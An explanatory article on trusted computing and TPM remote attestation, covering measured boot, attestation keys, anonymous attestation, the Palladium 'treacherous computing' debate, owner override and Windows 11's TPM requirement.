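# Trusted computing and remote attestation as a means of controlling personal computers

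## How a computer proves to others what software it is running

Trusted computing is a set of hardware and software techniques that let a computer measure its own state, protect keys from its owner and prove that state to others. Its central operation is remote attestation, in which a device sends a hardware-signed statement of its state to a distant party for checking. On personal computers the hardware is usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which stores keys and signed records of what the computer started with. A TPM can be a security chip or equivalent firmware in the processor. The Trusted Computing Group, a non-profit industry body, writes its specification. Microsoft's *Control the health of Windows devices* dates version 1.2 to February 2005 and version 2.0 to April 2014. More than a billion devices now include the group's technologies, according to its *New computing specification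 implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026), which announced the latest revision of TPM 2.0.

Employers use attestation to keep laptops that have been tampered with away from company data, and supporters regard it as an ordinary security tool. Critics have objected since the early 2000s that if a computer can prove to outsiders what software it is running, those outsiders gain some influence over what its owner runs. The argument has returned with proposals to build similar mechanisms into AI chips, which would let a government or a manufacturer verify where and how people use them. It has also returned with the question of whether the same methods could govern personal computers. The dispute depends largely on what the mechanisms record and who acts on those records.

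### Registers that only move forward

Remote attestation relies on cryptographic hash functions, digital signatures and certificates. A hash function turns data of any length into a short number of fixed length, called a hash or digest. Changing one letter of the data produces an unrelated hash, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from a hash to data that produces it. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given message, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. A certificate is a statement, signed by an authority, that a public key belongs to a particular person, company or device.

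A TPM keeps its own memory, apart from the computer it reports on. Some TPMs are separate components on the motherboard; others are code that runs on the main processor in a special mode that ordinary software cannot enter. In both cases the rest of the machine can reach the TPM only through a fixed set of commands. Among the things it holds are platform configuration registers, each with room for a single hash. Software can read a register but cannot write a value of its choosing into it. Apart from a reset, the only permitted change is an operation called "extend", which the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) defines as

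new = H(old || measurement)

where H is the hash function, || means "joined end to end", and the measurement is normally the hash of a piece of software.

When the computer powers on, the processor runs a fixed set of first instructions. These hash the next piece of software, extend a register with the result, and only then hand over control. That piece does the same for the one after it. In a toy version with three-digit numbers, the register starts at 000, and a simple rule replaces the real hash function. For each new measurement, the computer multiplies the register's old value by 31, adds the measurement, and keeps the last three digits. It measures its firmware, then its bootloader (the small program that starts the operating system), then the kernel, the operating system's core. Suppose the computer starts up twice, and between the two runs somebody alters the bootloader, changing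 its measurement from 077 to 613.

| Component measured | Intact: measurement | Intact: register | Altered: measurement | Altered: register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Bootloader | 077 | 849 | 613 | 385 |
| Kernel | 905 | 224 | 905 | 840 |

The kernel is the same in both runs, but the register ends at 840 instead of 224 because each value depends on all the earlier ones. The result also depends on the order of measurement, so measuring the intact kernel before the intact bootloader would produce 064.

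An attacker's altered bootloader is already running when the kernel is due to be measured, so it can send the TPM any number in place of the kernel's measurement. In the toy example, it can hide the alteration by sending a false measurement of 289, which brings the register back to 224. With SHA-256, a standard hash function with 256-bit outputs, finding such a number would take about 2^256 attempts. The bootloader also cannot erase its own measurement, which the firmware recorded before the bootloader ran.

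Someone who has never seen a final value such as 840 before can learn little from it, so the computer also keeps an ordinary log of the individual measurements. The checker replays the log through the extend rule. If the result matches the register, the log is accurate, and the checker can examine each entry. The log needs no protection of its own, because an altered log will not reproduce the register.

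The chain cannot verify its own beginning. If the first instructions misreport what they measure, none of the later measurements can be trusted, and no later check will reveal the fault. The Trusted Computing Group calls a component like this a root of trust and defines it as one whose misbehaviour cannot be detected. Outsiders have to rely on certificates from the companies that built these components.

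### Keys the owner can use but not read

Any program could send a false register value across the internet, so the receiver needs evidence that the value came from a genuine TPM. To make this possible, the manufacturer gives each chip a secret random seed, from which the chip derives a key pair called the endorsement key, and issues a certificate for the public half. The private half stays inside the chip, and the owner can have the TPM use it or forbid its use, but cannot extract it.

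The endorsement key normally decrypts data rather than signing it. For signing, the TPM creates as many separate attestation keys as its user wants. An attestation key signs only digests that the TPM itself has computed. Every statement the TPM generates about its own state begins with a fixed marker value. When outside software submits data for signing, the TPM checks whether the data begins with that marker and, if it does, will not sign it with an attestation key. This prevents a user from getting a signature on a fake report that includes the marker.

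A certificate authority uses a challenge to check that an attestation key is in the same chip as a certified endorsement key. It encrypts a secret so that only the endorsement key can recover it, and ties the secret to the exact identity of the attestation key. The TPM releases the secret only if that attestation key is loaded in the same chip. If the computer returns the correct secret, the authority issues a certificate for the attestation key. The 2026 revision keeps endorsement keys for encryption and attestation keys for signing, and adds a quantum-resistant algorithm for each.

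The signed report is called a quote. The remote party chooses which registers to check and sends a nonce, a fresh random number. The TPM hashes the chosen registers together, adds the nonce, its firmware version and counters of how often it has restarted, and signs the result with an attestation key. The nonce stops a user from recording a good quote, altering the bootloader and then replaying the old quote. In TPM 2.0 the quote contains only the combined hash of the registers, so the computer has to send their values separately, and a register might change between the quote and the reading of the values. The specification suggests reading the registers before and after the quote, or checking the values against the quote locally and repeating the process until they match.

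### From the device to whoever decides

The standard terms for the next step come from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, distinguishes the verifier, which judges whether an attestation is acceptable, from the relying party, the service that uses that judgement to decide whether to grant a request. The verifier compares the evidence with reference values, which are the measurements expected of acceptable software, and with endorsements, which are statements about what the hardware can be trusted to do. Manufacturers typically supply both.

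The messages can travel by two routes. In the "passport" arrangement, the device sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and can show that result to any number of services. In the "background check" arrangement, the device sends its evidence to the service, which forwards it unread to the verifier and waits for the result. Birkholz and colleagues list three ways the passport route can fail: the verifier rejects the evidence, the service rejects the verifier's result, or the verifier is unreachable, which locks out even a sound machine.

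Employers can use remote attestation on Windows devices to control access to email and files. After startup, the device sends its boot measurements to the Health Attestation Service, a cloud service that Microsoft runs, and gets back an encrypted report. The employer's device management software requests that report from the device, sends it to the service for checking and receives a readable version. The management software compares this version with the employer's health rules and notifies the identity provider, the system that handles logins, which then allows or denies access. The management software can come from another vendor. An employer that buys everything from Microsoft still sets the rules, but one company then supplies the operating system, the verifier and the software that acts on the result.

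Nothing in this sequence stops the computer from running any program. In the worked example, a quote of 840 is as valid as a quote of 224. According to the Trusted Computing Group, a platform may enter any state, including an insecure one, but must report it accurately, and someone else decides how to respond. The group defines trusting a machine as only knowing what behaviour to expect of it, in the sense that people expect a thief to behave like a thief.

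So the party that receives the attestation decides whether to refuse. *Turtles All The Way Down* (McCune, Perrig and colleagues, 2007) describes a bank whose server asks a customer's computer for an attestation and turns it away if the software is not on an approved list. Another bank could accept the same attestation. The paper also notes that the bank has no secure way to tell the customer that the check failed, since malware on the computer can display a fake login page and report that all is well. In a use case from Birkholz and colleagues, a manufacturer stores an encrypted machine-learning model on a device it has sold and releases the decryption key only after the device attests. The possible attackers in this case include the customer who owns the device.

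This arrangement gives whoever reads the report leverage only because the owner cannot edit the report. Owner override, a proposal to let owners make their computers attest to any state they choose, would remove that leverage. In practice, physical possession of the machine also weakens it, because it gives the owner ways to present false quotes. Birkholz and colleagues note that a verifier may reasonably trust devices on its own premises but not those in other people's hands.

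### Secure Boot, measured boot, sealing and attestation

People often confuse attestation with three other functions that share some of its parts. Suppose the altered bootloader from the example is on a Windows laptop.

Secure Boot may stop boot software from running. The firmware holds one database of accepted signing certificates and hashes and another of revoked ones, and it starts only boot software that matches the first and not the second. Secure Boot needs no TPM and sends nothing to anyone. Microsoft requires manufacturers to enable it by default on computers certified for Windows, and Microsoft's own certificate is in the accepted database. According to Microsoft, changing these databases requires either an update signed with the right key or an authorised user physically present and using the firmware menus.

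The altered bootloader still starts if it carries an accepted signature or if the owner has switched Secure Boot off. Measured boot then records its hash in the TPM, and startup continues as usual. In *Remote Attestation*, an engineer's account of using the method on fleets of servers, Wisehart (2026) points out that measurement can expose a malicious driver even when it has a valid signature, because it checks the code itself rather than who signed it. This requires somebody to know the correct hash for every acceptable version of each piece of software measured.

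Sealed storage lets software store a secret in the TPM that the chip releases only if certain registers have certain values. BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows, keeps its key this way. If the register holds 840 instead of 224, the TPM does not release the key, and Windows asks the user for a recovery key. This check does not involve a network. The developer Matthew Garrett (mjg59) explained in *A short introduction to TPMs* (2013) that choosing the registers takes some judgement. Including the register for firmware settings locks the user out after any change in the settings menu, but leaving out the register for the firmware itself lets an attacker replace the firmware unnoticed.

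Updates cause the same problem because new firmware produces new measurements. A TPM can avoid this by accepting any set of values that a designated key has signed. The computer can hold that key, or, as Wisehart describes, a central authority can hold it and approve updates remotely. The authority then decides which software versions unlock the data.

Only attestation lets an outsider detect an altered bootloader. It is also the mechanism an ordinary Windows user is least likely to have running. Secure Boot is on by default, but Microsoft ships health attestation disabled, and a security product or an employer's management software has to turn it on.

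### Proving a chip genuine without naming it

An endorsement key is unique and permanent. If a computer showed it to every website that asked for an attestation, the sites could combine their records to track that computer, and deleting cookies would not stop them. The specification therefore discourages direct use of the key and recommends separate signing keys for separate purposes. To disguise the restart counters in a quote, the TPM adds a different offset for each key, because the counters and firmware version together could otherwise identify the chip. Separate keys alone do not solve the problem, because each needs some proof that it belongs to a genuine TPM.

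The older solution is a privacy certificate authority. The TPM makes a new attestation key for each service. The authority checks the TPM's endorsement key and certifies only that the new key belongs to a genuine TPM, so the service never sees the endorsement key. But the authority can tell which chip each key belongs to, so users lose their anonymity if it keeps records and shares them with the services, or if someone steals them. mjg59 added that anyone who broke into such an authority could also fabricate attestations. No public authority of this kind existed in 2013, and many TPMs lacked the manufacturer's certificate that the scheme needs. He judged the threat to users' freedom small at the time, largely because that infrastructure was missing.

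Direct anonymous attestation removes the intermediary that could track each chip. An issuer certifies a secret key inside the chip once. After that, the chip can prove to anyone, with help from its host computer, that it holds a certified key without revealing which one. The Trusted Computing Group adopted the method for TPM 1.2, and Intel has used a variant called Enhanced Privacy ID in its own chips.

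The chip proves that it knows its secret key x without revealing it. The proof uses a publicly known element g of a mathematical group in which computing g^x is easy but recovering x from it is infeasible. The chip picks a random r and publishes E = g^r. Hashing E together with the message gives a number c, and the chip returns s = r + c·x. The checker confirms that g^s = E·(g^x)^c, which holds only if the chip knew x, while the random r keeps x hidden. The computer then combines this proof with a freshly randomised form of the issuer's certificate, so that g and g^x look different every time. A service that needs to recognise returning devices can also ask for the hash of the service's name raised to the power x. This value is the same on every visit to that service but doesn't match the values the device gives to other services.

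The design has needed repair. *One TPM to Bind Them All*, published by Camenisch, Chen and colleagues in 2017, reviewed flaws that other researchers had reported. Acar and colleagues had found that the TPM 2.0 commands let the surrounding computer choose any g and calculate g^x from the chip's answers, where x is the chip's secret key. Repeated queries could cut the strength of a typical key from 128 bits to 85. Malware that took over a computer could also use these queries to identify which old attestations that computer had made, so they were no longer anonymous. A separate flaw was in the proof that signatures could not be forged. An earlier fix for it had the chip add its own random number to each signature, but a sabotaged chip could hide identifying information in that number. Camenisch and colleagues proposed revised commands with security proofs, and the Trusted Computing Group had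 already accepted some of the changes when the paper came out.

Even a flawless anonymity scheme hides only the chip's identity. The list of software in the attestation can be distinctive enough to identify the computer, and in 2007 McCune and colleagues knew of no solution to that leak. Anonymity also doesn't stop a bank from turning away a computer for running the wrong kernel.

### After the kernel has loaded

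A boot quote describes only the computer's startup, so it does not cover a browser, game or video player opened later, or an attack that takes over the running system without changing what the TPM recorded. Secure Boot's protection also ends once the Windows kernel has loaded. Wisehart leaves later attacks to other security software, and attestation can at least confirm that this software was present at boot.

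Runtime measurement includes ordinary programs in the chain. The Linux kernel can hash each program before it runs and extend a register with the result. In the terms of Birkholz and colleagues, the kernel becomes the measuring layer for the applications above it and adds claims about them to the evidence.

The final register value is hard to interpret because, although startup follows nearly the same order every time, people open programs in any order. McCune and colleagues observed that the possible configurations are all the orderings of all the subsets of the installed software. For just ten programs that comes to 9,864,101, each with its own final register value. The log lets a verifier look up the entries one at a time, but the verifier must then judge every program listed, including any the owner has just compiled. Recording who signed a program instead of its exact hash shortens the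 list of programs to judge, but leaves unsigned software unknown. Scripts are harder to identify because the program that runs them has the same hash whatever they do. Unless the system also measures the files a program reads, the record doesn't show which script ran.

A verifier can get much of the same control with less work. The Trusted Computing Group describes two ways of extending trust from one piece of software to the next. One is to measure the next piece and let someone judge it. The other is to know that the current piece enforces a rule about what may follow. Device Guard in Windows works the second way. It can restrict the system to approved drivers and applications, and the Health Attestation Service checks whether it is on. A boot quote can establish that the computer started with such a component in place, so a relying party that trusts the component does not need a list of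 the programs a person will open later, which the quote cannot provide.

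## The "treacherous computing" dispute over Palladium and its successors

By 2002, Microsoft had already planned a way round the limits of a boot quote. Its project, code-named Palladium and later renamed the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base, would have set aside a protected part of the PC for a few sensitive programs and left the rest of Windows as it was. Newsweek, which broke the story, called it one of the riskiest ventures the company had ever attempted and noted that it had to become ubiquitous to succeed.

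In *An Overview of Palladium*, the Microsoft software architect Brian LaMacchia described the system's aim as protecting software from other software. Windows lets drivers and other add-ons run inside its kernel, where a single malicious one can read or change anything. His examples of attacks that might result included a virus that trades a random stock and one that posts the victim's tax records online. Palladium would give the processor a second, "trusted" mode and make some pages of memory accessible only in that mode. A small security kernel called the nexus would run in this mode and manage protected programs called agents. Biddle (2002), a Microsoft employee who had worked on the project since 1997, replied to critics in *dangers of TCPA/palladium*. He explained that the nexus could load days after Windows had started, because the design treated both Windows and the firmware as untrusted.

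The TPM came from a separate project. An industry group, the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA), wrote the first specification and became the Trusted Computing Group in 2003. The TPM did nothing to protect memory, keyboards or screens, and Biddle said that Palladium could not run on the then-current version. But Microsoft was also a member of the alliance and wanted future chips to serve both designs. Much of the later argument was about whether critics could fairly treat the two projects as one.

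### The four features

Microsoft divided Palladium into four features, all needing new hardware. Memory curtaining stops programs from reading or altering each other's memory, even when an intruder controls the operating system. Secure input and output protects the path between the user and the program. A trusted USB hub would carry keystrokes to the nexus, and a trusted graphics processor would receive the picture over an encrypted link, so spyware could not log passwords or copy the screen.

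Sealed storage would work as it does in a TPM, except that the chip would tie each secret to the hash of the nexus, and the nexus would likewise keep secrets for each agent. *Trusted Computing*, Schoen's 2003 paper for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, gives the example of a private diary. SirCam, a worm then circulating, emailed its victims' files to random strangers. If the diary were sealed, strangers who received it could not open it, and neither could an editing program that somebody had tampered with.

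Remote attestation in Palladium worked much like a TPM quote, but it covered the nexus, so a server could verify that it was dealing with, for example, Microsoft's nexus on an Acme computer. LaMacchia justified the other three features as defences against malicious code, but said that attestation "breaks new ground" because it lets a distant party believe facts about a machine. Biddle pointed out that a service could require one particular agent but could not find out what else was running. That would stop a bank from objecting to a customer's other software, but it would not hinder a film studio, which needs to know only that its own approved player is at the other end.

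### The case against

Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, wanted people to reject the whole plan. His 2002 essay *Can You Trust Your Computer?* renamed it "treacherous computing" because it would ensure that a computer "will systematically disobey you". The PC would hold keys that its owner could not see, and proprietary programs would use them to control which other programs could run and which documents a person could open. These programs would keep downloading new rules. Studying the terms beforehand would not help, since the company could change them once people depended on the program. Stallman imagined an employee who receives an immoral order by email and forwards it to a reporter. The reporter could read it on an ordinary computer, but a treacherous computer would not open it. He called supporters' claims of benefits "often correct, just not important", because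 other methods could deliver the benefits without hardware that works against its owner.

Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, based his case on economics. In *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, Anderson (2003) argued that ultimate control of a PC would pass from its owner to whoever wrote the software on it. Each application would follow rules from its publisher's server, including rules about which other programs could use its files. He gave the example of a law firm that wants to leave Microsoft Office. In 2003 it only had to install a rival product, retrain its staff and convert its files. Under trusted computing, once a thousand clients had sent it protected documents, it would need a signed permission from each of them. Anderson wrote that economists value a software company at roughly the total cost its customers would face in switching to a competitor,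 so a company with a mature product can grow faster than its market only by making it harder to leave. European law let competitors reverse engineer a file format, but they would need the keys to make use of that right.

Anderson also expected the technology for blocking piracy to be used for censorship. Media players would download blacklists of pirated songs, and the same lists could include any file. He thought the police would first use them against an image of child abuse, litigants would then use them against libellous documents, and a dictatorship would eventually use them to delete everything a dissident had written.

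Schoen's objection was narrower. He accepted that all four features could improve security, and he corrected other critics by pointing out that neither design required a computer to block any program. He worried that attestation would remove a protection people hardly noticed they had. Outsiders cannot force someone to use the software they prefer if they cannot tell what that person is using. When Microsoft's MSN site briefly turned away rival browsers, users set their browsers to identify themselves as Microsoft's. Samba, a free program that lets other systems exchange files with Windows machines, exists because its developers worked out Microsoft's protocol for themselves. With attestation, a server could detect such imitations and refuse them.

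A year later Schoen (2004), in *EFF Comments on TCG Design, Implementation and Usage Principles 0.95*, added that this could happen without anybody intending it. Before a service accepts a new platform, somebody has to establish that the platform is secure, which might cost millions of dollars. Services would pay to examine the most common systems first. Less common ones would work with fewer services, lose users, and become even less worth examining. His example was Netrek, an old online game whose developers publish the source code and want other people to write their own versions. Its servers accept only officially approved copies to prevent cheating, so players who build the game from the published code can't join. This objection depends less on suspicion of Microsoft than any of the others, and promises of good behaviour don't answer it.

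### What the critics predicted

The critics made some predictions specific enough to check, though few were unqualified forecasts. The last column distinguishes what a writer expected from what he thought the technology would make possible.

| Prediction | Made by | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| Word processors lock documents so that rival programs cannot open them | Stallman, Anderson | Possible |
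| File servers and messaging services refuse competitors' software | Schoen | Possible |
| Websites and banks turn away unapproved browsers or operating systems | Schoen | Possible |
| Authorities or companies remotely erase or block files on people's own computers | Anderson, Stallman, Schoen | Anderson expected it; the others thought it possible |
| Free operating systems cannot run, or modified versions lose access to protected services | Stallman, Anderson | Stallman thought it possible; Anderson expected the loss of access |
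| Films and music play only on approved software or a single computer | Stallman, Anderson | Expected |
| Game publishers use attestation against cheats and shut out independent versions of their games | Schoen | Possible |
| Minority platforms lose access because nobody pays to examine them | Schoen | Very likely |
| The security chip moves inside the main processor, where it is harder to attack | Anderson | Possible |
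| Switching trusted computing off becomes intolerably costly by 2008 | Anderson | Possible |

### Owner override

Schoen thought one change, owner override, could repair attestation. Suppose the owner of the laptop in the earlier toy example replaced the bootloader on purpose. The laptop's register now holds 840, but her bank accepts only 224. Under the existing design, she can send an honest quote or none, and the bank turns her away either way. With owner override, she enters her owner credentials at the machine and chooses the configuration she wants the bank to see. The chip then signs a quote of 224, which the bank cannot distinguish from an honest one.

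The bank could then infer from a valid quote that nobody had changed the software without the owner's knowledge, but not that the software was unchanged. Malware that arrived over the internet could not use the override, which requires the owner's physical presence, so an infected laptop would still report 840. The bank could keep demanding attestations, but it would gain nothing by demanding them from an unwilling customer.

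Employers would keep nearly everything they wanted, because a company would hold the owner credentials for its laptops and its staff could not misreport what they were running. Anyone who needs to trust a computer but distrusts its owner would lose out. Schoen acknowledged that game publishers could not stop cheats and that film and music publishers could not enforce copy protection. Projects that use volunteers' computers for scientific calculations could neither rely on the results nor hide the data from the volunteers. Policies that protect people from their own mistakes would remain hard to enforce. He considered these losses acceptable because PCs had never offered these things.

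Physical presence is also a limited safeguard, because it stops a virus but not a fraudster who telephones the owner and talks her through the steps. In 2004 Schoen acknowledged that the proposal needed user-interface research that nobody had yet done, and he offered alternatives. The simplest was to give the owner a copy of the private key that signs attestations, or to let her generate the key and load it into the chip. Any verifier would then have to trust her as well as the hardware.

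Another alternative would remove attestation but keep sealed storage. The owner would start the computer from a disk she trusted and seal a secret to that state. If the computer could later produce the secret, she would know that it had started in the same state. A stranger would learn nothing from the secret, because only the owner knows which state it was sealed to.

Schoen also suggested making attestations slow to check. The chip would mix a random number into the register values before signing them, then withhold the number so the verifier would have to find it by trial and error. With a 30-bit number, this would take an average of about 540 million guesses per quote. That would be manageable for an employer checking 200 laptops, but might not be for a website checking ten million visitors. Since a verifier could split the guessing among many computers, Schoen preferred a kind of puzzle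 whose steps must be done in sequence.

Member companies of the Trusted Computing Group had a serious objection to owner override. One firm might send trade secrets to another under a contract that limits who may read them. If the receiving firm can make its computers attest to anything, it can secretly break the contract, so the sender has less reason to trust its promise in the first place. Schoen replied that such uses were mostly speculative. He suggested special certificates that would let two named organisations trust each other's machines without letting a mass-market software company do the same, but he had not worked out a mechanism.

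### The defenders' replies

David Safford of IBM Research, speaking for himself, gave the most detailed rebuttal in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (Safford, 2002). He tested his statements on a computer with the alliance's chip, running both Windows and Linux. An earlier edition of Anderson's FAQ had described the chip as taking charge when a PC starts. Safford answered that the chip only responds to requests and cannot control what the computer executes. The lists of approved hardware and revoked serial numbers that the critics described did not exist in the specification or in any product. An owner could disable the chip in the firmware settings or unplug IBM's version. IBM had never recorded the chips' endorsement keys, because no customer had asked for it, so outsiders could not yet verify that the chips in its machines were genuine.

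Safford called copy protection "stupid" and denied that the chip was meant for it. A chip that enforces rules against its owner has to withstand attacks by an owner with laboratory equipment, and this one was not designed to. He thought condemning the chip because a bad application might use it was like banning encryption because terrorists use it.

Safford was right about how the chip worked, and by August 2003 Anderson was describing it as a passive monitor. Anderson's new edition still mentioned a list of approved hardware, but now said that the nexus would check it. Biddle had already denied that it made any difference to Palladium whether software was certified. Safford expressly defended only the alliance's chip, not Palladium.

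Palladium's defenders argued mainly that owners would have a choice. LaMacchia promised that the hardware would run any nexus, that Microsoft's nexus would run any application, and that its source code would be open to review. Biddle said that owners would decide what to disclose. He also said he knew of nothing a person could do on an existing PC that Palladium would prevent, and invited readers to prove him wrong. The disguised browsers used by visitors to MSN are a fair counterexample, because the browsers would still run but the disguise would stop working. Schoen accepted that owners could refuse to attest but thought it made little difference, because they would be under enormous pressure to agree. *Should Consumers Trust Trusted Computing?* (Hariton and Palihapitiya, 2006), a study for a Canadian consumer group, likewise warned that people who refused might be barred from some servers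 and transactions.

Biddle put off answering the charge about copy protection, but other evidence suggests that copy protection was at least part of the plan. The privacy group EPIC used freedom of information law to obtain government documents that, according to its page *Microsoft Palladium*, discuss using Palladium for digital rights management. According to *Palladium summary?*, a set of mailing-list notes from July 2002, some people working on the project thought that anyone who creates digital information should be able to set and enforce any policy for its use. Stallman objected to that premise.

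The Trusted Computing Group answered its critics with a set of design principles, circulated in draft in 2004 and published the following year. The group still lists owner control, privacy and interoperability among the principles' aims. Stefan Bechtold, who reviewed the 2005 edition for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2005), quoted its central commitments that owners should opt in and that coercing people into using the chip is "not an appropriate use" of the technology. But the group called the document guidance, not binding terms, and admitted that it could do little to stop a determined manufacturer from ignoring it. It owned no patents that it could have licensed on condition that manufacturers followed the principles. Anderson thought the group should have organised itself to own such patents, but Bechtold doubted that the member companies would ever have agreed.

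The wording was also loose. The 2004 draft allowed coercion where it was "completely appropriate", and suggested that a bank might soon become insolvent if it did not insist on remote attestation. Schoen pointed out that no bank insisted on it at the time, and that even the recent wave of phishing had not led to any well-known bank failures. Bechtold saw a problem with the word "owner", which the principles define as the party whose policy the machine enforces. At home, that is normally the person using the computer, but a mobile network operator might regard a customer's phone as part of its own system and claim the owner's role.

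### From Palladium to Amutable

Microsoft never released Palladium in the form it had announced. It intended Palladium for the next version of Windows, code-named Longhorn, but by January 2006 Hariton and Palihapitiya could find no clear timetable and reported suggestions that it would miss that release. They attributed part of the trouble to a wider redesign of Windows that would have forced independent developers to rewrite their programs. Longhorn went on sale as Windows Vista without the nexus, although it did include BitLocker, which relies on the TPM. Meanwhile PC makers kept adding the chips, without the software that had caused most of the alarm. One analyst whom Hariton and Palihapitiya cite expected nearly 95 per cent of new computers to have a TPM by 2010.

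Stallman changed his assessment twice. In 2015 he wrote that the TPM had been "a total failure" as a way to enforce copy protection through attestation, and that there was no immediate reason to keep it out of a computer. By 2022 he considered the danger real, writing that TPM 2.0 could support attestation properly and that some banking apps already refused to run on phones with modified versions of Android.

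The argument returned in January 2026, when Amutable, a new company in Berlin, announced that it would bring "verifiable integrity" to Linux systems. One of its founders was Lennart Poettering, the developer of systemd, which manages startup and background services on most Linux distributions. The user hornedhob posted the announcement on Hacker News under the title *Lennart Poettering, Christian Brauner founded a new company* (2026), and it drew 736 comments. One reader linked to Stallman's essay and asked what the company would do to prevent the future it described. Aleksa Sarai, a founding engineer, replied that this was not the intention and that the company's plans for attestation were based on "users having full control of their keys". Sarai added that businesses with strict security rules also preferred that arrangement.

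That reply could describe two very different designs, because Sarai did not say which keys the promise covered. If users hold the keys that approve boot software, they decide what their computers will start. But if the key that signs the quotes stays in the chip, certified by the manufacturer, a bank can still see that a customer has built her own kernel and refuse to serve her. Users could prevent this only by controlling the signing key, as Schoen proposed in 2004.

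Some readers welcomed the technology for cash machines and transport systems, or for checking that nobody had tampered with a remote server. The sceptics mostly accepted that Sarai was sincere but asked how long the promise could last, since someone might buy the company or large customers might want different rules. One reader feared that user-held keys would give governments an easier target. The reader argued that a government would currently have to ban Linux to take control of Linux computers away from their owners, but if that control came to depend on user-held keys, it would only need to ban the keys.

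## Windows 11's security-chip requirement and Microsoft Pluton

In 2021, six years after Stallman called the TPM a failure, Microsoft made it a requirement for Windows 11, the current version of Windows. A PC must have a TPM 2.0, firmware that supports Secure Boot (which doesn't have to be turned on) and a processor on Microsoft's list. With a few exceptions, the list begins at Intel's eighth generation and AMD's Ryzen 2000 series, so a PC with a TPM 2.0 can still be ineligible because its processor is too old. According to Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 26H2 system requirements and hardware compatibility explained*, the 2026 release keeps the requirements of the two versions before it.

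Microsoft presented the rule as a way to raise the minimum level of security on every new PC. Its launch announcement, *Windows 11 enables security by design from the chip to the cloud*, cited a survey in which 83 per cent of businesses had experienced a firmware attack, while only 29 per cent were putting resources into protecting firmware. The TPM would keep encryption keys and login details out of reach of malware. Newer processors would let Microsoft turn on virtualization-based security by default, which uses the processor's support for virtual machines to separate a small protected area from the rest of Windows, somewhat as Palladium's nexus would have done. Microsoft also said that "secured-core" PCs, which have extra firmware protection, were twice as resistant to malware, but those PCs combine many defences, so the figure doesn't show how much the TPM contributes.

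Microsoft still insisted on the TPM about ten months before Windows 10 support ended. Hosking (2024), writing for the company in *TPM 2.0*, called the chip a "non-negotiable standard for the future of Windows" and told company administrators not to disable the check for it. He argued that TPM 2.0 supports more kinds of encryption than version 1.2 and keeps cryptographic work away from the main processor. He also credited the TPM with ensuring that only trusted software starts, but Secure Boot does that and doesn't need a TPM. The argument about keys is stronger, because without a TPM, an encrypted laptop must either store its disk key where a thief can find it or ask its owner for a password at every start.

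Engadget's *Microsoft confirms the Windows 11 TPM security requirement isn't going anywhere* took Hosking's wording as a sign that Microsoft would crack down on workarounds. But Pureinfotech reports that people may still be able to install the 2026 release on an unsupported PC, at their own risk, from an installation file or a USB drive. It says such a PC can have an unlisted processor and the older TPM 1.2. The installer checks the hardware locally and doesn't have to send a TPM quote to a remote verifier, so the rule is much easier to get around than remote attestation would be.

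### The PCs still on Windows 10

Microsoft ended support for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025. Estimates of how many PCs still use it vary widely. StatCounter, which estimates market shares from website visits, put Windows 11 at 68.93 per cent of desktop Windows in July 2026, down 0.96 points in a month, according to IT之家's *2026 年 7 月全球桌面 Windows 份额* (2026). That leaves about 31 per cent for all other versions, most of it Windows 10. Hale's *Windows 10 still powers 1 in 6 PCs* (2026) put Windows 10 at only 16.9 per cent of Windows PCs that month. The two counts probably cover different groups of machines. Le Comptoir du Hardware's *Windows 11 a 5 ans* (2026) reported that Windows 11's share was above 70 per cent by its fifth anniversary in October.

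Microsoft said in 2021 that more than a billion people used Windows. At one PC per person, those shares would mean between 170 million and 310 million machines on older versions. This range doesn't measure how many PCs the requirement shut out, because it includes some whose owners could upgrade but haven't, and leaves out PCs that failed the test and that people have already replaced.

The requirement, which was meant to make PCs safer, also has a security drawback. It forces some owners to choose between buying a new computer, installing Windows 11 unofficially and staying on Windows 10, which Microsoft no longer supports. Hale reported that the average Windows 10 device had around three times as many active known vulnerabilities as the average Windows 11 device.

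### At home and at work

On a home PC, the TPM mostly protects the disk and the sign-in. BitLocker seals the disk key to the startup measurements, as in the earlier example. In Windows Hello, the sign-in system, a PIN, fingerprint or face scan unlocks a private key that the TPM protects, and the computer uses that key to answer a challenge from the account's server. A stolen PIN is useless without the PC. Neither function gives an outsider a list of the software on the computer.

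A managed company PC can use the same chip for attestation. Microsoft's *Windows enrollment attestation* describes a check made when a PC joins Intune, the company's device-management service. The PC needs a TPM 2.0 and a certificate for an attestation key. Intune then checks whether the keys that identify the PC to Intune and to Entra, Microsoft's login service, are inside the TPM. If they are, an intruder can't copy them to make another computer pass as the managed PC. Virtual machines cannot pass the check, even with a simulated TPM. An administrator can see each PC's name, user and TPM manufacturer, and the reason for any failure.

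Later checks determine what the PC may open, such as documents in SharePoint. Azure Attestation, a Microsoft cloud service, is the verifier, and Intune applies the employer's policy. When the first Pluton laptops appeared, Microsoft (2022) planned to send more information about each device in the same way.

A PC that hasn't been tampered with can also fail the check. Microsoft lists network faults, outdated TPM firmware and a TPM that needs a reset among the causes, and warns that fixing TPM problems usually means wiping the computer. An employee whose laptop fails can ask the IT department to run the check again. If a bank applied the same check to its customers, those with faulty TPMs would have no such department to help them.

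A home PC with Windows 11 has nearly everything needed for the same kind of check. The gaps in certificates that reassured mjg59 in 2013 have narrowed. Every PC certified for Windows 11 now has a TPM 2.0, and Windows PCs can obtain attestation-key certificates over the internet. Home users are therefore protected more by how few services request attestation than by the technical limits of their PCs.

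### The recovery keys that Microsoft gave to the FBI

In January 2026 Forbes reported that Microsoft had given the FBI the keys to three encrypted laptops, and Microsoft confirmed it. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Shared BitLocker Keys With FBI, Raising Privacy Fears* (2026) traces the request to a search warrant in Guam, where investigators suspected fraud in a pandemic unemployment scheme. The FBI served the warrant in early 2025. Gizmodo's *Microsoft Reportedly Turned Over BitLocker Encryption Keys to the FBI* calls this the first known case of Microsoft giving BitLocker keys to law enforcement.

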